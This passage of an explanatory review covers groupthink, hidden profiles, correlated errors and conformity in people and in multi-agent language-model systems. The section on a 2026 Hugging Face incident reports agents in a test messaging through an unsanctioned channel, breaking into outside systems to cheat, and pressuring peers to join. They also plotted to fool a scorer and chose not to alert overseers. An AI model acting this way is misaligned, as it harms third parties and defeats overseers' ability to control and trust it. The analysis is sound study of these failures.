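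A fairer test is to check whether Janis's conditions were more common before groupthink decisions than before careful ones. McCauley did this for six groupthink decisions and two careful ones. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, so neither condition could explain why only some went wrong. He also checked each decision for six other conditions, and found 21 out of a possible 36 (58%) in the groupthink decisions and 5 out of 12 (42%) in the careful ones. Without Watergate, the groupthink figure drops to 50%. McCauley concluded that isolation, a leader who promotes his own option, and similarity among members were the best predictors, but eight decisions are a very small sample.

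Philip Tetlock and four colleagues (1992) did what Esser calls the most ambitious analysis of this kind. They used published histories to study ten decisions, including Janis's original seven. They described each group with a Q sort, in which a rater arranges statements about how a group works from least to most characteristic. They then compared each group's profile with those of ideal cases of groupthink and careful deliberation.

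The profiles confirmed Janis's classification of his seven cases. Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fit the pattern of groupthink, but two American rescue missions that Janis had suspected did not. When Tetlock and his colleagues tested the causal chain, they found that the organisation's faults were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking. But the raters relied on books written after the outcomes were known, so hindsight may have strengthened some of these links.

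Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) found support for the last link, from defects to bad outcomes, in a study of 19 international crises. The more defects they found in a decision, the worse it turned out for American interests and the more it increased conflict. But this pattern would hold whether groupthink or something else had caused the defects.

In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using evidence that had come out since Janis wrote. He argued that Kennedy sought more outside advice than Janis thought, and that he made the final decision himself, relying more on his own reading of the situation than on any consensus. The second point is weaker evidence against Janis, because a president who decides alone can still be misled if his advisers hide their doubts. But if Kennedy did consult outsiders, his group was less isolated than Janis described, which undermines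 one of the causes Janis gave for groupthink in his best-known case.

### What the laboratory shows

Experimenters can create Janis's conditions instead of looking for them afterwards. In a 1977 experiment, Flowers gave teams of students a school personnel crisis to solve. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers told each leader either to press for their own solution or to encourage other people's ideas. Teams whose leaders encouraged ideas proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

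Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies, and most of those that tested directive leadership agreed with Flowers. In Leana's 1985 study, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's solution, although members privately agreed with it less. Aldag and Fuller object that this finding is almost true by definition, since a leader who discourages other ideas will hear fewer of them. The finding is still useful because it shows that members didn't make up for this by raising the missing options themselves.

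The evidence that cohesion causes groupthink is much weaker. Leana found more self-censorship in groups that were not cohesive, the opposite of what Janis predicted, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with those they know. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine experiments by Brian Mullen and colleagues found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion may lead to worse decisions in large groups when it is based on members liking each other.

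Janis's defenders can reply that students who have just met are nothing like a president's inner circle. In 1992, Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues tried to build cohesion in some groups by having members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. They also put some groups under threat by telling them that training classes would watch a video of their work if they did badly. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would expect, but groups with neither cohesion nor threat did poorly too.

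| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Directive leader | Among McCauley's best predictors | Fairly consistent support |
| Isolation | Among McCauley's best predictors | One study, mixed results |
| Similar members | Among McCauley's best predictors | None of the eleven studies varied it |
| No set procedure | Part of the faults Tetlock's analysis supports | Some support in three of four studies |
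| Stress | Did not predict groupthink | Some support, from few studies |
| Cohesion alone | Did not predict groupthink | Weak or no support |

The mixed results for isolation come from a 1986 study by Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari. Isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as the theory predicts, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. The evidence that isolation causes groupthink therefore comes mainly from the historical decisions.

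### Is anything left of the theory?

Aldag and Fuller concluded that the full model had little support. They knew of no study that had tested all of it or whose results all agreed with it. Esser read much of the same evidence more generously and credited the theory with producing useful research. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because parts of the chain look sound but cohesion, the part Janis considered most important, doesn't.

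The word has remained popular despite this. Turner and Pratkanis's *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998) lists decisions that people have blamed on groupthink, from Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union to Ford's launch of the Edsel, an unsuccessful car. Yet researchers had published fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself since 1972. Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

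In 2005, Robert Baron argued that the symptoms of groupthink appear in all sorts of groups and often don't get stronger under Janis's conditions. He proposed that groupthink instead requires members to identify with the group, know its norms and doubt their own ability to judge the question. The last condition would fit those of Asch's subjects who thought their own eyesight was at fault. Baron's account fits the experiments better but explains less, because if ordinary groups show the symptoms all the time, the symptoms can't explain why only some of those groups make disastrous decisions.

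### When each member holds a piece of the answer

Groupthink researchers rarely know what the right decision was or which facts the group missed. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which they knew both. They asked small groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. The facts as a whole favoured one candidate, but Stasser and Titus divided them so that each member's share favoured another. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

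Suppose three people have to choose between Anna and Ben for a job. Anna has six strengths and Ben has three. All three know Ben's three strengths, but each knows only two of Anna's, a different two for each person. Everyone arrives preferring Ben, by three strengths to two. If they pooled what they know, they would prefer Anna, by six to three.

A group can fail here by chance alone, without any wish to agree. Say each person has a 20% chance of mentioning any particular fact he knows. Each of Anna's strengths has a 20% chance of coming up, because only one person can mention it. Each of Ben's has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³), because three people can. On average, each person hears 0.8 of the four strengths of Anna's that he didn't know, so he finishes with 2.8 points for Anna and still has three for Ben.

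Stasser and Titus's groups mostly missed the best candidate when members had to pool their facts to identify him. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 studies of this kind of task, called a hidden profile. Groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts in its favor were scattered among members than when every member had all the facts. They also spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew than on facts only some members knew.

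### Hidden profiles for language models

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran this kind of test on 15 language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate. The villagers can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or up to North Hill. All four agents know that West City and East Town have comfortable places to stay, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there.

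Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents have to combine these facts to work out that the bridge will soon flood and the tunnel is blocked, so the village should take the driveway up to North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

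The full test has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own share of them. Each model did every task ten times, and the score is the proportion of agents that chose the right option.

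After discussion, the agents were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts from the start. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, while GPT-5-Nano did no better than before it. Models that did well on the tasks alone did not reliably do well in a group. These models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

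Li and colleagues also gave their three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people. Group members chatted online for up to 15 minutes, and each earned a dollar for a right answer, plus another if the whole group got it right. The table compares these groups with groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| Share choosing the right option | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of the facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
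| Own share of the facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, no discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

People did worse than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but better when group members had to get the facts from each other. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last rows for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. This doesn't mean that people are generally better than AI agents at sharing facts. In another experiment, apparently on the same three tasks, groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents were right 88.9% of the time, while groups of GPT-5-Mini agents were never right.

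To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could put the facts together well once they had them, but they hadn't shared them all in the original discussions. This may be partly due to the prompt, which limited each message to one or two sentences and so forced the agents to choose what to mention.

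An agent might keep quiet about a fact because it doesn't realise that the others don't know it. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 agents that they had different information, accuracy on the three handwritten tasks rose only from 23.3% to 36.7%. Asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Li and colleagues noticed that weaker models tended to agree on an option before the important facts had come up, whereas the best ones said when a point was new to them and asked for more.

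Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, most group sizes had only five to seven tasks, and the tasks were harder to solve with more agents because each agent held one fact and the group needed all of them. If each agent has an 80% chance of stating its fact, three agents will state all the facts 51% of the time, and seven agents only 21%.

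The discussions had at least one of Janis's defects, a poor search for information, but this may not be groupthink. The agents had no leader, no threat and no reason to be loyal to each other, and as the job example shows, a group can miss a hidden profile without any wish to agree. People and models both fail in this way, but that doesn't prove that they do so for the reason Janis gave.

### The Hugging Face incident

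In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to message each other, and about 700 went on to break into Hugging Face's systems, hoping to learn how to cheat on the test. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a group of agents that looks a lot like an organisation.

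The agents called themselves a "collective", exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed norms for working together, including a right to veto each other's actions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents acting as recruiters pressed those with little left to lose to risk their own tasks for the group. One recruiter argued that the sacrifice would save "hundreds" and asked the agent it was recruiting to "please honor commit".

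Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some wrote this in their reasoning and carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* quotes an agent that wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and then answered, "That's not my task." OpenAI says some agents refused to take part.

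Several of Janis's conditions were present. The agents had no contact with the people in charge, nearly all of them were copies of one model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Some of them also rationalised what they were doing. Discussion failed to correct an error they shared. They believed the test's scorer would read their records to look for cheating, and they spent days on ways to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer.

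But several of the symptoms are missing. Agents that call an attack unethical don't believe in the inherent morality of their group. The published accounts don't describe contempt for outsiders, or self-appointed guards who kept bad news from the others. The agents also tried several plans side by side, and the agent that had given out so many assignments lost interest in the attack when it didn't get the result it wanted. Janis wrote in 1989 that "practically all" of the symptoms must be present, along with the conditions and the defects, so by his standard this wasn't a clear case of groupthink.

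The agents may have acted alike without any peer influence. About 95% of those involved were copies of the same model, and they were taking the same test under similar instructions. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, and participation rose steeply after one of them reported a breakthrough. The agents could have been following the crowd, but we would also expect this pattern if hundreds of near-identical agents with the same goal received the same useful news.

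This explanation works less well for some of what the agents did for each other. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't volunteer to ruin it. Agents also obeyed each other's vetoes. At least once, an agent proposed using its illicit access to email a real person, then dropped the idea because another agent objected. Peers evidently changed what some agents did, though not necessarily because the agents had anything like a wish to belong. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from peers as ordinary instructions.

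The investigation covered only agents that had used the message board, so it can't show what the rest would have done if they had found the same opening alone. To separate peer influence from similarity, researchers would have to give the same model the same test and the same opportunity to cheat, with and without messages from other agents. The investigators also worked for only six days and had AI agents do much of the reading, and they warn that these AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

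## When members share a leaning, does the group strengthen it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face may have acted alike simply because nearly all of them were copies of one model. Similarity can hurt a group even if its members never communicate. When most members lean towards the same wrong answer, a vote makes it the group's decision, and discussion may strengthen the leaning.

### What a vote does to errors

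In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. Suppose voters choose independently between a right and a wrong option, and all have the same chance of being right. If that chance is above half, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

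If five voters each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 94% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that all five are right (32.8%), exactly four are right (41.0%), and exactly three are right (20.5%). If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one voter alone. More voters make both effects stronger. With 25 voters, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time if each is right 80% of the time, and about 15% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

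Now suppose the five are copies that always answer alike. The vote is then one answer counted five times, so it changes neither the 80% nor the 40%.

Copies of a language model usually vary a little in their answers, but a vote among them still adds little accuracy if the same questions mislead them all. Suppose there are 100 questions, 80 ordinary and 20 misleading. Each agent is right 95% of the time on the ordinary questions and 20% of the time on the misleading ones, so it averages 80%, like the voters above. A majority vote among five such agents is right 99.9% of the time on the ordinary questions but only 6% of the time on the misleading ones. Its overall score is 81%, compared with 94% for five voters whose errors are independent. The vote removes nearly all the random slips on ordinary questions, but it also overrules most of the right answers to the misleading ones. This happens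 even though the agents don't influence each other, because they find the same questions misleading.

An answer key would show which questions were misleading. Moral questions seldom have one, so a group can't tell from its own vote whether it is correcting its members' errors or outvoting the few who are right.

### How often models make the same mistake

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, while picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3,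 matched on 99.9% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more overlap in their mistakes. More accurate models also overlapped more, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they more often make the same ones. Some of this overlap could come from errors in the answer keys, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing a mistake.

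Newer measurements show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for questions that every model gets wrong, since a vote can't pick an answer that no model gave. He tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. He had expected about 2% from the overlap between pairs of models, so checking models two at a time can understate how often a whole panel fails together. Discussion could solve such problems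 only by producing an answer that no member started with, as some human groups seem to have done on the selection task.

Averaging gives errors a better chance to cancel than voting does, because an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters for rough estimates of 529 quantities. They split each answer's error into a part shared by all of the model's attempts at that question and a part that varied between attempts. In the typical model, the shared part accounted for 91% of the variation in error, so averaging 30 attempts reduced the error by only 1.7%. If each model's attempts had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

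The attempts were otherwise independent, as in the example of the misleading questions. The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the shared error. Errors in the answer key also explained little of it.

Combining answers can still help when the members make different mistakes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of council meetings, using the same model with different inputs. They scored 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% alone, and 87.7% with a vote. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

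### Group polarization in people

Discussion can also strengthen what a group's members already think. In 1961, James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked management students to advise people facing risky choices, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Working alone, each student first stated the lowest chance of success that would make the risk worth taking. Groups of students then discussed the same cases and agreed on an answer for each. The groups accepted more risk than their members had, on average, when answering alone.

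Psychologists called this the "risky shift", but the name was too narrow, because in some cases groups became more cautious. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) found the same shift in attitudes that had nothing to do with risk. After group discussion, French secondary-school students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more, and their rather unfavourable view of Americans worsened. Group polarization is the general name for this tendency of groups to end a discussion further in the direction their members already leaned.

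One explanation is that members hear new arguments. Suppose there are six arguments for a plan and three against. Each of three members knows two for it and one against, and none of their arguments overlap. Everyone arrives slightly in favour, by two to one. After they pool what they know, everyone is in favour by six to three. Nobody has given in to anyone, and if the arguments are sound, becoming more favourable is reasonable.

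The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold the admired view at least as firmly as those around them. Someone who considers himself fairly daring may find that the others are just as daring, and take a more daring position to stay ahead of them. He only needs to learn their positions, not their reasons. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes contribute, with persuasive arguments usually having the larger effect.

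Copies of one model should have less reason to polarize after reading each other's arguments, because each copy could have come up with most of those arguments itself. If they still become more extreme, they may be counting the same considerations several times.

### Spread, extremity and confidence

People use "amplification" for three different changes: a view spreads to more members, it becomes more extreme, or members become more confident in it.

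Suppose five people rate a proposal from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). Four give it +2 and one gives it −3, so the average is +1. If the dissenter gives in and says +2, the average rises to +2. The view has spread through conformity, which looks like polarization even though the four supporters are no more extreme than before. The view would become more extreme if the four moved to +3. They might also stay at +2 but feel surer of it because nobody disagrees any more.

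When a shared leaning spreads to more members, the group loses dissenters who might have caught an error. When the leaning becomes more extreme, the group acts more drastically, and when members become more confident in it, they are less likely to check it. Most experiments on language models measure only how far the leaning spreads.

### When a small bias takes over

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses a model from physics to predict when a weak leaning will spread through a whole group. Physicists use the model to explain how a piece of iron can suddenly become magnetised when each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

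In the simplest version, identical agents choose between options A and B. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, so m is 1 if everyone picks A, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone picks B. The expected value in the next round is

m(next) = tanh[(λzm + b) / T].

Here b is each agent's own bias towards A, z is the number of peers it reads, and λ is its conformity, the pull of each peer's answer. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The function tanh leaves small numbers nearly unchanged and brings large ones to just under 1.

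While m is small, each round multiplies the existing imbalance by roughly λz/T. The imbalance levels off if this ratio is below 1 and grows until nearly everyone agrees if it is above 1. With a bias of b = 0.05 and a temperature of 1, an agent answering alone chooses A 52.5% of the time, a leaning that few tests would detect.

| Round | Share choosing A, λz = 0.5 | Share choosing A, λz = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
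| 1 (alone) | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 68.9% |
| 6 | 54.9% | 85.2% |
| Eventually | 55.0% | 93.9% |

This calculation assumes a very large group. In groups of three to ten agents, chance matters more, and the sharp threshold becomes a gradual rise.

Okawa tested the model on choices with no right answer, such as whether Jane or John should coordinate a security detail and who should arrange the food. The agents saw each other's choices but no reasons. As predicted, groups at low temperatures settled on a shared choice within a few rounds even when the individual bias was weak, and groups at high temperatures mostly did not. She found a similar pattern in more realistic tasks. In one of them, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that recommended investments concentrated on American shares at low temperatures and earned worse returns.

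Low temperature strengthens the pull of peers, but it also makes each agent act on its own bias more consistently. In the formula, lowering T from 1 to 0.05 raises the share of lone agents choosing A from 52.5% to 88%. A biased consensus at low temperature therefore isn't always evidence that agents influenced each other. Okawa's plots show bias growing from round to round in some groups, which is better evidence of influence.

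Her estimates of conformity add to the doubt. When she fitted the formula to discussions of the gender task, the estimate was highest for DeepSeek V3 and also positive for the Llama models. It was negative for the GPT models, which would mean that their agents moved slightly away from their peers. When conformity is negative, the formula has no threshold at which a small bias snowballs. Yet agents running a GPT model also reached a biased consensus in her experiments, which may have come more from their own leanings than from their discussion.

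Mixing different models weakened the effect. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents with a group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, and varied how strongly she biased the agents towards one option. m ended between −0.7 and 0.5 in the groups of identical agents, and between −0.5 and 0.2 in the mixed group. The most lopsided result therefore fell from about 85% of votes for one option to about 75%.

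The formula explains why. Models with different biases and different levels of conformity tip over at different points, and biases in opposite directions partly cancel. But if all three models lean the same way, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they often will, mixing them can make the threshold less sharp without removing the bias.

### Habits that no single agent showed

Groups of agents can also develop preferences that their members don't show when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters but didn't know it belonged to a larger group.

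With all four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter, although the rules only rewarded matching one partner at a time. Over many games, some letters won far more often than others, which would be unlikely if the letters were equally attractive. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents showed no detectable preference in their first choice.

To see where the preference came from, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, such as Q and M. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. They treated the two letters alike until the third encounter. By then, some agents had failed to match twice, with the two players swapping letters in between. Agents with one such history chose M 85% of the time, but agents with the same history with Q and M exchanged chose Q only 45% of the time. A small asymmetry like this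 gives one letter more matches, and each match makes an agent more likely to use that letter again.

The agents had no measurable bias when their memory was empty, but they were biased in how they reacted to experience. A developer who tested the model with a single question would miss this bias.

In this game, agreeing is the right thing to do, and no letter is a wrong choice. The result shows that a group can acquire a bias that its members don't show at first, but it doesn't show that the group will adopt a bad one.

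### Larger groups are more predictable, not wiser

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". For each of four models, they recorded the probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

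Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created one where none had been visible, and sometimes reversed an existing one. For example, single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups could also settle on different words when their models had almost identical individual preferences. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

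For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", which began with no clear preference, the outcome depended on the size of the group.

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome. In a large group, luck averages out, so a slight bias in how agents react to their history almost always decides the outcome. Condorcet's jury theorem describes a similar effect in voting. Adding voters reduces the effect of chance, which makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is more likely right than wrong, and less likely to be right if each voter is more likely wrong.

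The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test with ten agents may be a poor guide to a system with a thousand. A few large Llama groups never settled. Choosing "African" over "White" in a matching game harms nobody, and Flint and colleagues stress that "misalignment" in their title means a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

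### Persuading a neutral agent

The agents in these games exchanged only choices. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), agents exchanged arguments in more than 2,500 debates on questions such as universal basic income and the death penalty. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it, and after each of three rounds a GPT-4o agent instructed to stay neutral chose the most persuasive debater. The study's "conformity rate" is the share of rounds in which the neutral agent sided with the proposal. It doesn't measure errors, because these questions have no agreed answer.

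| Arguing for the proposal | Arguing against it | Rounds won by the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Two larger models | One larger model | 63.5% |
| One larger model | Two larger models | 39.4% |
| One larger model | One smaller model | 74.3% |
| One smaller model | One larger model | 39.8% |
| One larger model | Two smaller models | 66.3% |
| Two smaller models | One larger model | 42.2% |

The neutral agent favoured the side with more debaters, but it favoured the larger model more strongly, and one larger model usually beat two smaller ones. This resembles Ko and colleagues' finding that capable models often write more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

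The majority's advantage may come from making more arguments rather than from its size. A side with two debaters could present more of them, and the neutral agent's task was to judge which were persuasive. The experiment therefore can't separate two explanations from the human research, persuasive arguments and social comparison.

Choi, Kim and colleagues also report group polarization. In a debate with eight agents against one, the majority began by calling for a balance between elite and public education and ended by calling for the abolition of elite schools. This is one of the few observations about extremity rather than spread, but it is a single example. The statements came from different agents, all instructed to argue for that side, so they show that the rhetoric escalated but don't show that any agent's view became more extreme.

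### When agreement looks like certainty

Groups can also look more certain without becoming more accurate. Copies of one model share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent voters. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. All eight samples agreed straight away on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A system that stops discussing as soon as everyone agrees, as this one did, never re-examines those answers.

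Discussion can create the same false reassurance even when members disagree at first. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams debate their estimates for three rounds, the spread between members' answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. Agents that revised their estimates alone improved just as much. Anyone who took the narrow final range as a margin of error would trust the estimate far too much. The narrower spread doesn't show whether individual agents became more confident.

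## Do people and models give up moral judgements under peer pressure?

Moral questions rarely have an agreed correct answer, so we have to decide what counts as a moral error before we can ask whether peers lead anyone into one.

### Four ways to call a moral judgement wrong

One standard for right and wrong is a norm that nearly everyone accepts. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) described an experiment to 20 undergraduates in which a scientist orders a volunteer to give a protesting man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. He asked the students when the volunteer ought to stop, and none thought anyone should go past 255 volts. By their standard, a volunteer who continues to the end has done wrong. But this standard only settles easy cases, and nearly everyone in a society can accept a norm that is wrong, as people in many societies accepted slavery.

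Another standard is the subject's own judgement when alone. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) records a model's answer to a dilemma before the model reads anyone else's view, then measures how far the answer moves. This method needs no outside authority on what is right. However, it doesn't distinguish a model that gave in from one that heard a better argument, and it can't detect an error that every member already made alone.

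A researcher can instead compare answers with those of a human sample. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, take their moral questions from ETHICS, a collection with an agreed label for each answer, though they say they don't regard the labels as moral truth. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on who is in the sample, and a whole sample can share a prejudice.

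The last standard is consistency across equivalent cases. If someone approves of an action but condemns it when the same story is reworded, at least one of the answers is mistaken, even if nobody knows which. Wang and Koch reworded about 16 dilemmas in two ways and found that models kept the same favourite answer across the original and both rewordings for only 50 to 75% of the dilemmas. But an agent can be consistent and wrong every time, and deciding which cases are equivalent can be a moral question.

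### People among moral majorities

In 2013, Kundu and Cummins ran Asch's experiment with moral dilemmas instead of lines. Participants judged whether an action was permissible, either alone or among confederates who usually gave the less common verdict. Compared with people who answered alone, those among confederates judged actions more harshly when the confederates condemned them and more leniently when the confederates approved.

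In a similar experiment, Lisciandra and colleagues (2013) asked participants to judge violations of moral norms, social norms and norms of decency. How much participants conformed depended on the kind of norm, but even their judgements about moral norms shifted towards the group's opinion, especially when the others were more noticeably present.

Bostyn and Roets (2017) gave participants dilemmas in which someone can harm one person to save several others. Participants conformed to majorities that upheld the rule against harming, but not to majorities that favoured doing so to save more people.

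This asymmetry is hard to explain by informational influence alone, since a majority's verdict should be evidence whichever way it goes. Normative influence explains it more easily, because approving a killing that everyone else rejects may make someone look callous, which is worse than the risk of looking squeamish for refusing to kill when everyone else would. But Kundu and Cummins found that people also moved towards approving what they would normally condemn, so the asymmetry may not hold for every kind of moral question.

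### Milgram's peers

These participants only had to state a judgement, whereas Milgram's subjects had to act on theirs. In the standard version, the experimenter told each subject, a man from the New Haven area, to teach word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and to punish each mistake with an electric shock. The fake shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts, and the learner, who was a confederate, protested more and more as they rose. In most versions, the experimenter ordered the subject to continue.

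The table compares versions with and without peers, who were all confederates. The last three rows come from *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which collected the results of all 23 versions.

| Orders to continue | Peers | Subjects who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 26 of 40 |
| Yes | Two refused partway through | 4 of 40 |
| Yes | Two obeyed throughout | 29 of 40 |
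| Yes | One gave the shocks while the subject read out words | 37 of 40 |
| No | None | 1 of 40 |
| No | Two always proposed a stronger shock | 7 of 40 |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, the number of subjects who obeyed fully fell from 26 to 4 when two peers refused to continue. One peer walked away from the shock machine after 150 volts and the other after 210. By the next shock level, 25 of the 40 subjects had also stopped, compared with 8 at the same point without peers. Milgram wrote that none of his other variations undermined the experimenter's authority as effectively.

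Of the 36 subjects who stopped, 27 said they would have done so without the peers. Those 27 were 68% of all the subjects, but only 35% had stopped when there were no peers. Asch's subjects also underestimated how much their allies had influenced them.

Conformity explains only part of this effect. Milgram pointed out that the refusals gave some subjects the idea of stopping and showed them that nothing terrible happened to people who did. The refusals also made the experimenter look less powerful and left the subject solely responsible for the shocks. But normative influence could still work in the victim's favour. The two peers stayed in the room, and one subject said he had stopped because he did not want to look "callous and cruel" to them.

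Peers who obeyed had much less effect, raising the number of fully obedient subjects only from 26 to 29, which could easily be due to chance. This resembles Bostyn and Roets's asymmetry, but Milgram had a simpler explanation. The people who would have given in to obedient peers may already have given in to the experimenter, leaving hardly anyone for the peers to persuade.

If he was right, peers should be able to increase harm when nobody is giving orders, and there is some evidence that they can. When subjects chose the shock level themselves, one of 40 went to the maximum. When two peers always proposed going higher, seven of 40 did, even though the lowest of the three proposals set the shock, so each subject could have kept it down by himself. If peers had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. In another version, the experimenter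 left, a single peer suggested the shock levels, and 4 of 20 subjects went to the maximum.

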